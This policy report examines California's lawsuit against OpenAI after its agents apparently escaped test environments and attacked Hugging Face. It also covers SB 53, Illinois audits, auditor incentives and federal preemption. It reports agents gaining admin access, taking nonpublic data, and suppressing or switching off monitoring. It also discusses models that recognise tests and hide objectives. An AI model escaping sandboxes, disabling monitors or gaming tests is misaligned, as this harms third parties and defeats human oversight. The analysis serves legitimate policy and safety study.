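Court filings are normally public, so a lawsuit under SB 53 would be hard to miss, but an investigation or a private warning to a company could go unnoticed. In February, Bonta's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The nearest thing to an official ruling on SB 53 is Cal OES's statement that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty under the law.

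### From the attack to the lawsuit

Other states made the first formal demands. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen more states, including Texas and Florida but not California, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. None of the fifteen states appears to have had a transparency law for frontier developers, so they had to rely on general laws.

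The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including its policies for running tests safely and any internal concerns or recommendations about additional safeguards. They warned that courts could punish the company for destroying them. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish this kind of material, but the records could show whether staff had asked for closer monitoring before the attack and how managers replied.

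In the letter, the fifteen states also told OpenAI not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing, and to stop testing its models on complex cyberattacks until it could show that it could do so responsibly. The letter can't force OpenAI to stop the testing, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let California demand that either.

California's own investigation became public in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bonta's office then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that can be issued before a lawsuit is filed. The Los Angeles Times also dates the subpoena to September, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October.

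The reported dates of the subpoena probably differ by only a day. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had served the subpoena "yesterday" and had made the investigation public "last month". The office posted the announcement late on 30 September and updated it the next morning. If it wrote the announcement for release on 1 October, it served the subpoena on 30 September, and some reporters used the date of the announcement instead.

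In the same announcement, the office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, which could include SB 53, though it didn't name that law. Bonta had told a conference in September that he was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after the subpoena. The state says OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have held several briefings without handing over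 the records the state wanted.

The dispute also suggests that SB 53 hadn't given the attorney general the information he needed. Developers send their confidential reports to Cal OES rather than to him. If he had already received a full account of OpenAI's lost agents, he would have had less reason to complain about blog posts.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and leaves room for up to 100 more. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", which means it believes them to be true but hasn't proved them. No court has ruled on any of them.

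One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to International Business Times UK, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. According to International Business Times UK, the argument is that unsafe testing does too little good for society to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and anyone who uses the internet.

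In the complaint's introduction, the state contrasts several assurances it says OpenAI gave the public with what it believes happened.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
| --- | --- |
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
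| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from causing real damage | It tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed safeguards while training and testing models, and broke its own internal policies |

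This claim's success will probably depend on OpenAI's exact words. "Constant oversight" is a fairly specific promise, so the state could disprove it by finding a weekend when nobody was watching. "Robust" monitoring is easier to defend because it is vague, as is also true of vague promises under SB 53.

In February, OpenAI had also publicly admitted that its monitoring of internal Codex use could flag bad behaviour only after it happened. OpenAI could cite that admission to show that it hadn't hidden the problem, or the state could use it to show that OpenAI knew about the problem five months before the attack.

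Some of the state's evidence is more recent. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The disclosure doesn't prove what OpenAI knew in July, but it supports the state's argument that the danger continues, which matters if the state wants a judge to order changes.

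Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint's figure comes from OpenAI, which the state says admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As International Business Times UK points out, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a website it wasn't supposed to visit.

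The state alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's models took nonpublic data from Australian government websites in June. Myrow reports that OpenAI says it hasn't identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, and that the state disagrees, citing the Australian case.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer statement, in which the company says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, and created a process for finding and disclosing further misalignment.

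The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also entered real organisations' systems. It also reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models only by instructing them. If METR is right, OpenAI's rivals may have similar weaknesses.

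But the response doesn't address the core of the state's case. A company can mislead the public about a problem that all its competitors share. And most of the steps OpenAI lists came after the attack, while the state mainly asks whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. These are press statements, and OpenAI will presumably answer the allegations in more detail in court.

### Does SB 53 appear in the case?

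The caption of the complaint cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the start of the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Neither the introduction nor the press coverage of the suit mentions SB 53, OpenAI's published frameworks or any report to Cal OES.

SB 53 could still appear in the remaining pages as support for another claim. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let a plaintiff prove one by showing that the defendant violated some other law. The attorney general could argue, for instance, that OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaking the safety framework the law requires, and that this was an unlawful business practice. He could make the same argument with anti-hacking laws, which seem to fit better when agents broke into other people's computers.

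The introduction's closest reference to SB 53 is its claim that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This might include the published Frontier Governance Framework or Preparedness Framework, but "internal" would be an odd word for documents that anyone can read on the company's website. If the state had a strong case that OpenAI had broken its published framework, it would probably have said so early and named the law. SB 53 therefore seems to be at most a minor part of the suit.

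### Why use older laws?

The press coverage doesn't include Bonta's reasons for relying on older laws, so the explanation here is an inference from the laws and his office's past actions.

Reluctance to confront the AI industry is not a good explanation for the lack of enforcement under SB 53. The Los Angeles Times notes that AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued one of the two companies, and chose to bring a broader case than SB 53 would have allowed.

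The older laws cover more of what happened than SB 53 does. The state's main objection is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. SB 53 prohibits careless testing only if it breaks the framework OpenAI published under the law, and that framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards. A judge might also have to decide whether a hacking test counts as internal "use" of a model. Public nuisance law lets the state argue directly that the tests put too many people at risk.

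The state is also seeking an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which the older laws allow but SB 53 does not. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the injunction Bonta wants would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair practices and give up profits from them.

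Some of the claims may also be easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law. In a government case, the state generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. SB 53's ban covers fewer subjects and has a good-faith exception. If OpenAI had sincerely written that its test environments were secure, it might avoid liability under SB 53 because of either limit, but it could still lose under the older law if the statement would have misled an ordinary reader.

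The simplest case under SB 53, where a company promised a particular test and skipped it, requires no proof of danger or deception. A nuisance claim is much less certain because the judge has to weigh the harm against the value of the conduct. OpenAI could argue that companies test whether a model can hack to discover the danger before releasing it. The state would answer that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a properly sealed environment.

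State lawyers also know the older laws well. Bonta has argued for at least a year that he doesn't need special AI laws to act. In The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), he said of AI companies that "all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply". The California Attorney General's Office had also formally advised AI businesses that existing California law covered them, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

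Other states have done the same. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 under consumer protection and nuisance law, though over harm to ChatGPT's users rather than escaped agents. The Associated Press counts at least eight states with similar suits. By comparison, no court appears to have interpreted SB 53, so Bonta would have had to argue about what the statute means before arguing about what OpenAI did.

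### What the penalties would amount to

California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, and found both named defendants responsible for all of them, the total would be small:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

A single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, two and a half times as much. But courts don't have to count violations by incident. In other cases under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts have counted customers or misleading messages, which could give a far larger number here because so many people use OpenAI's products. The table uses 100,000 misled customers as an illustration. It compares each total with annual revenue of $20 billion, since OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 a little above that.

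| How a court might count | Unfair Competition Law, two defendants | SB 53 maximum, one developer | Share of $20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One violation | $5,000 | $1 million | Under 0.0001%; 0.005% |
| 80 violations | **$400,000** | **$80 million** | 0.002%; 0.4% |
| 100,000 misled customers | $500 million | Not a likely way to count | 2.5% |

The state would be very unlikely to win the full $80 million, because losing control of an agent doesn't in itself violate SB 53. The state would have to show that in each case the developer broke a promise in its framework, failed to file a required report or made a false statement. It would also have to persuade a judge to impose the maximum penalty every time.

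On the simplest count, neither law threatens OpenAI financially. The company takes in $20 billion a year, or $400,000 about every ten minutes and $1 million in less than half an hour. A higher rate per violation would make little difference. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation in its own suit, according to PPC Land (2026), and at that rate 80 incidents and two defendants would come to $1.6 million.

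An injunction could cost OpenAI far more than the $400,000 penalty. If a judge ordered the company to seal its test environments properly before running any more hacking tests, and this delayed a new model by a month, OpenAI would lose about $167 million in sales, assuming the model would have brought in a tenth of its revenue. That is more than 400 times the penalty. OpenAI would also have to pay for the monitoring.

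### What the lawsuit could uncover

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" as well as an order to improve safeguards. That accounting would come through discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask, for example, who saw the warning signs in May and what they did about them. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could keep much of this from the public.

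Discovery might also produce evidence for the first real case under SB 53. OpenAI's statutory framework describes how the company reviews risks before accepting them, but outsiders can't tell whether it carried out those reviews for the models that attacked Hugging Face. If the records showed that staff had skipped a required review, Bonta could try to add an SB 53 claim to this lawsuit, which relies on older laws, or bring a separate one.

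## Do mandatory disclosure and outside audits change what companies do?

Mandatory disclosure and outside audits have both changed companies' behaviour in other industries. A disclosure rule made some American mines safer, and a reform of outside audits led factories in Gujarat, India, to pollute less. Nobody knows yet whether either will work on AI companies. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit, and not until January 2028.

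### The Illinois audit, step by step

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reports incidents to the state, because that duty is in another section. But the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents, and the auditor must check whether staff followed that description.

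The company chooses its own auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that has worked with outside specialists could qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't require the company to change auditors periodically.

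Imagine a company whose framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a senior safety officer will sign off the results before release. The audit might go like this:

1. The auditor asks for the company's records. It is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.
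2. The auditor compares the records with the framework. It lists the year's four releases, looks for a test result and a signature for each, and finds that one model went out two days before the safety officer signed.
3. The auditor decides whether the company "substantially complied". It describes the late signature if it considers this a material deviation, gives the company's explanation, and may recommend a better process.
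4. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. If the safety officer signed only because the chief executive threatened to replace her, the auditor should say so here.
5. The lead auditor signs a report that also lists the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed.
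6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Only the company is entitled to receive the full report. Officials can ask for access, but the company may make the same redactions for them as for the public. Yet the act exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" officials from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, and the company must keep it while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

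A company can face a penalty under the act for failing to have the audit done or for breaking its framework, but not for a bad audit result. The late signature would be an example of breaking the framework. The company would have to publish the audit's evidence of that breach, because the act doesn't let it redact information for being embarrassing. This publication requirement may turn out to be the most useful part of the audit for enforcement.

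An auditor could also settle some disputes that outsiders can't. In September 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had considered a loss-of-control tier for GPT-6 Astra, as its framework seemed to require. An auditor with the internal records could probably find out quickly. But the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or 2029.

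### Following a framework and having a good one

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois audit as "independent verification." The audit does verify compliance, but it doesn't verify safety. If a framework calls for ten hours of attempts to break a model's safeguards, an auditor who confirms the ten hours has to report that the company complied, even if most experts would want a thousand. The auditor's recommendations under the act also concern how to improve compliance, so they wouldn't naturally include a longer test.

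There are good reasons to limit an audit in this way. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a signature came before a release, but might disagree widely on whether ten hours of testing was enough. An auditor that judged whether safety measures were adequate would also be making safety policy for an industry while taking money from the company it was judging.

A company with a weak framework could receive a clean audit every year. This is a realistic possibility, since even the highest-scoring framework in the 2025 SaferAI study earned only about a third of the available marks. Readers who took a clean audit as certification of safety would be worse informed than if there had been no audit.

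Vague promises make it harder for an auditor to check compliance without judging adequacy. When a company promises "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, the auditor can accept the company's view of what is appropriate or form its own, which would mean judging whether the safeguards are adequate. The auditor could also report that the promise was too vague to test. The act doesn't require such a finding, but a public one would give the company a reason to write something more precise.

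### California's two laws on auditors

California regulated auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would almost certainly count.

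The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't audit its own work, such as a testing system it designed for the company. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the work being audited. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

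The final version of AB 1405 bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job at a company only while they are working on its audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. Under the final law, an auditor could finish a report and join the company a month later, and an auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to judge the company favorably.

The auditor's report has to describe the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that wasn't assessed and any material gaps in the auditor's access. This could discourage readers from treating a narrow audit as a broad one. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The agency that registers auditors collects a description of each one's methods but doesn't test their competence, and it must state prominently that it isn't endorsing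 them.

SB 813 comes closer to certifying expertise. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing a system's risks and choosing how to measure them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses, and to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

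A designated organization reports to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and funding. It doesn't have to report what it found at any particular company, so the public won't learn from these reports whether a model is safe.

Companies' main incentive to hire an outside auditor will probably be legal. SB 813 treats an audit under one of the standards the agency identifies as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could use a favourable audit to argue that it had been careful, but the plaintiff could still try to prove otherwise.

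An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further towards auditing adequacy. The California Assembly analysis describes two kinds of audit in that version, one for compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law defines only the compliance audit, although the expertise it specifies would suit broader assessments. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls the two California laws a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. That seems right, especially since Newsom's November proposals would make independent testing compulsory.

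### Few auditors, chosen and paid by the companies

There may not be enough qualified people to do this work. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists four main outside evaluators of frontier models: METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which would make it an unusual choice for an Illinois audit. The other three are research groups that already work with some of the laboratories. This gives them useful experience but might make them reluctant to upset a company whose cooperation they need for their research.

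California's register could make the shortage worse if its fees are high. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 40 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $125,000 a year, which is a lot for a small non-profit. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the programme but doesn't require them to cover all of it.

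Supporters can reply that auditing signatures, dates and internal controls is ordinary work for an accounting firm, which needs AI specialists for only part of it. Developers also have until 2028 to build their compliance programmes, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, which gives auditors the same time to hire people. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both California bills as complementary measures that would help make AI companies accountable.

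The way auditors are paid is harder to defend. Illinois prohibits a fee that depends on the result, but a company unhappy with its auditor can choose a different one the next year. If an audit costs $2 million a year, an auditor that keeps the client for five years earns $10 million. The prospect of losing future fees gives it a reason to call a deviation immaterial, even if its contract doesn't reward it for doing so.

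Even an honest auditor might not get enough access. The act guarantees access to "materials" but doesn't expressly guarantee use of the model itself. An auditor could confirm from a log that a test happened, but might not be able to rerun it to check that the company reported the result correctly. A company could also argue that materials relevant only to adequacy aren't "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit.

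Illinois's audit requirement is still better than what outsiders have had so far. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the failures behind the Hugging Face attack. An Illinois auditor couldn't agree to skip a company's response to an incident if the company's framework described how it should respond.

### What safety tests can't establish

Some claims about a model are difficult to check even with extensive access. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between showing that a model can do something and showing that it lacks a hidden property. If a model writes working instructions for a cyberattack during a test, the test has established that it can. If a model behaves well in a test for hidden objectives, it may have none, or it may have recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour, and the test results would be the same in either case.

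A small calculation shows why passing may tell an auditor very little. Say the auditor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one would pass the test 99 per cent of the time. If a model with a hidden objective would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the probability to about 1 per cent:

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0105

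But if that model recognises tests and also passes 99 per cent of the time, the probability after a pass is still 5 per cent. The auditor usually doesn't know which situation applies. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models did distinguish tests from real use.

One paper calls an assurance "fragile" when independent people can't reproduce the check or when the evidence is too weak to support the claim, though the claim can still be true. The paper finds this problem in laws and policies from many countries, and puts SB 53 in its worst category because outsiders lack the access they would need to verify claims about catastrophic capabilities. This rating reflects the difficulty of checking a developer's claims more than the law's demands, since SB 53 never requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. The paper also wrongly implies that SB 53 has no civil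 penalties.

They propose examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If only 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe at the lower end of that range would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 999 honest ones. An auditor would still have to work out which of the 1,094 flagged responses were deceptive.

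Probes also require access to a model's internal workings, which outside evaluators don't normally have. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an evaluator reruns the developer's probes and related checks inside a secure computing environment, so the model's weights never leave that environment. They think the simpler checks are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full set isn't yet practical for models above about 405 billion. They also acknowledge that a probe might produce a reproducible result for the wrong reason.

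The Illinois audit can still be useful. Seth and Sankarapu agree that ordinary tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular capability. Many important safeguards also work without anyone knowing a model's objectives. The Hugging Face attack began with a test environment that agents could escape, and a competent auditor might have found the flaw by examining the network. But it would be a problem if a company passed its audit and then told the public that an independent expert had found its model safe.

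### What disclosure did for mine safety

The best evidence here that disclosure can change conduct comes from mining. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mine-safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the rule mainly drew investors' attention to existing information. Mine owners not registered with the SEC were exempt.

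Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) used this difference to compare the two groups of mines in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*. They found that the rule reduced both injuries and citations, which are notices that a mine has broken safety rules. In an early conference version of the study, they estimated that each fell by about 11 per cent.

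Labour productivity also fell, seemingly because of the extra safety. Managers presumably knew their companies' safety records already, but mutual fund holdings and the reaction of share prices to the disclosures suggested that investors had become more aware of safety problems.

Comparing the groups helps rule out causes that affected every mine, such as a fall in demand for coal. But the study wasn't a randomized experiment, so something else might have changed only for companies registered with the SEC. The result is still encouraging for transparency laws, because disclosure appeared to have an effect even though it revealed almost nothing new.

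### What happened when Gujarat changed its audits

The evidence on auditors comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to have environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois. The experiment tested an alternative to this system.

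The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules. Those plants no longer chose their auditors, who were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors checked the auditors' work by repeating some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58 per cent of plants under the old system.

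Random assignment makes it unlikely that the plants in the new group were cleaner to begin with. But the reform changed several things at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeated measurements. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants polluted less once audits became harder to fake, which shows why honest auditors matter to a regulator.

### What carries over to frontier AI

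The Gujarat result is a direct warning about the Illinois design, which keeps the arrangement that failed there.

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois, from 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's checks? | Yes, some of them | The act doesn't require it |
| What the auditor checks against | A legal limit on pollution | **Mostly the developer's own framework** |

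Illinois could copy some of the reform fairly easily. The state will already charge large developers for the cost of running the act, so legislators could let it collect the audit fees and pay the auditors too. A second auditor could recheck a random tenth of the files. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder with only a handful of qualified ones, and companies would object to being audited by a firm that had read a rival's unredacted safety records the year before.

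Better incentives wouldn't fix the problem in the last row of the table. An honest auditor in Gujarat could show that a plant exceeded the government's limit, whereas one in Illinois can show that a company exceeded a limit it set for itself. The company can avoid that finding by setting a looser limit.

Results are also much easier to measure in mines and factories than at AI developers. A second inspector can repeat a pollution reading, and a mine operator can count injuries. Even then, showing a modest improvement takes a lot of data. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers comparing two similar groups would need roughly 1,200 injuries in each to have a good chance of detecting an 11 per cent fall. If no AI catastrophes happen, researchers will have nothing to compare, and can't tell whether audits prevented them or they wouldn't have happened anyway.

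The small number of developers causes a similar problem. If a state chose three of six companies at random for stricter audits, and all three then behaved better than the other three, that pattern would arise by chance one time in twenty. California, New York and Illinois also use the same thresholds, so there won't be comparable American companies outside the laws to serve as a control group.

Investors pressed mine owners to be safer, but they may not do the same with AI developers. A mining company's safety record was a count of injuries and violations, which shareholders could compare across companies. AI companies publish summaries of different tests in different formats, and their investors may worry more about a competitor releasing a model first than about a small chance of catastrophe. Disclosure is more likely to work as it did in mining if AI companies have to report the same few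 numbers every year.

Some of those numbers could come from the audits. Auditors could count how many models a company released before finishing a promised test, how often staff overrode a safety officer, or how many earlier recommendations the company had ignored. These figures wouldn't show whether a model was safe, but researchers could track them from year to year to see whether companies' conduct had changed.

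## Could federal law or the courts displace the state laws?

Congress could override most of what the three state laws require, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would do so. A court could also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. President Trump can't cancel a state law on his own, although in December 2025 he ordered his administration to oppose state AI laws.

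A valid federal statute overrides, or "preempts," any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations only where Congress has given them the power. An executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal officials, can direct government lawyers to sue California, but SB 53 stays in force unless they win.

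### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives federal officials several tasks:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States on the list lose access to some federal broadband money.
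- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Two presidential advisers must draft a bill for Congress.

The order criticises a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination but doesn't name SB 53. Its FTC provision hardly applies to SB 53, which doesn't regulate a model's answers to users. The task force and the Commerce Department's list pose a greater threat because SB 53 is a disclosure law.

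The clearest result so far is in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That article, published on 29 November, mentions no suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though someone may have filed one.

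In Utah, the administration intervened against a bill before it could become law. The bill, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, had the same compute threshold as SB 53. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Political pressure may therefore do more to stop new state laws than to remove existing ones.

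The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force, so it can't preempt state law. State law could even make parts of the accord enforceable, because California could penalise a company for breaking promises it had copied from the accord into its statutory framework.

### Compelled speech and interstate commerce

The order suggests the task force could argue that a state law violates the Constitution by forcing companies to speak or by burdening commerce between states.

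The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies say things. SB 53 makes a developer publish which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it decides to release a model, and a challenger could argue that this forces the developer to state opinions. The argument has some precedent in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

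California could reply that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments have more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service. A model's release date and its score on a biology test are facts. A threshold for acceptable risk is partly a judgement, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own and describe it in its own words. This vagueness may make the law easier to defend in court, although it also makes the law hard to enforce.

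The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If the administration persuaded a court that requiring developers to publish a safety framework is unconstitutional compelled speech, a federal law with the same requirement would be open to the same objection.

The commerce argument rests on a rule that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A developer could argue that it can't build a separate model for California, so SB 53 in effect governs its releases everywhere. Pork producers made a similar argument against California's ban on selling meat from pigs kept in cramped conditions, since nearly all of that meat came from other states. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

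The states could also argue that they treat local and outside developers alike, and that a company can obey all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. The second argument would weaken if two states imposed contradictory requirements.

The closest test so far is xAI's suit against AB 2013, a separate California law. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). xAI argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal trial judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. This early ruling is encouraging for California, but it is not a final judgment.

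SB 53 should be easier to defend against trade secret claims than a law requiring summaries of training data, because it lets companies redact trade secrets. It may be harder to defend against compelled speech claims, because it requires companies to explain how much risk they accept, which is less purely factual than a summary of training data.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a much broader discussion draft they released in June, which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would preempt state laws on fewer subjects, but with no time limit.

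Much of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from the state laws, including the compute threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. Its yearly compliance audit is similar to Illinois's. The act goes further than the state laws on several points and less far on others.

| | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue last year | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
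| Minimum requirements for frameworks | A list of subjects | The Commerce Department sets them by regulation |
| Outside check on compliance | Illinois only, from 2028 | Every year |
| Outside check on adequacy | **None** | **At least every six months, for very large developers** |
| Theft of weights, or loss of control | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable within 72 hours, hurt or not |
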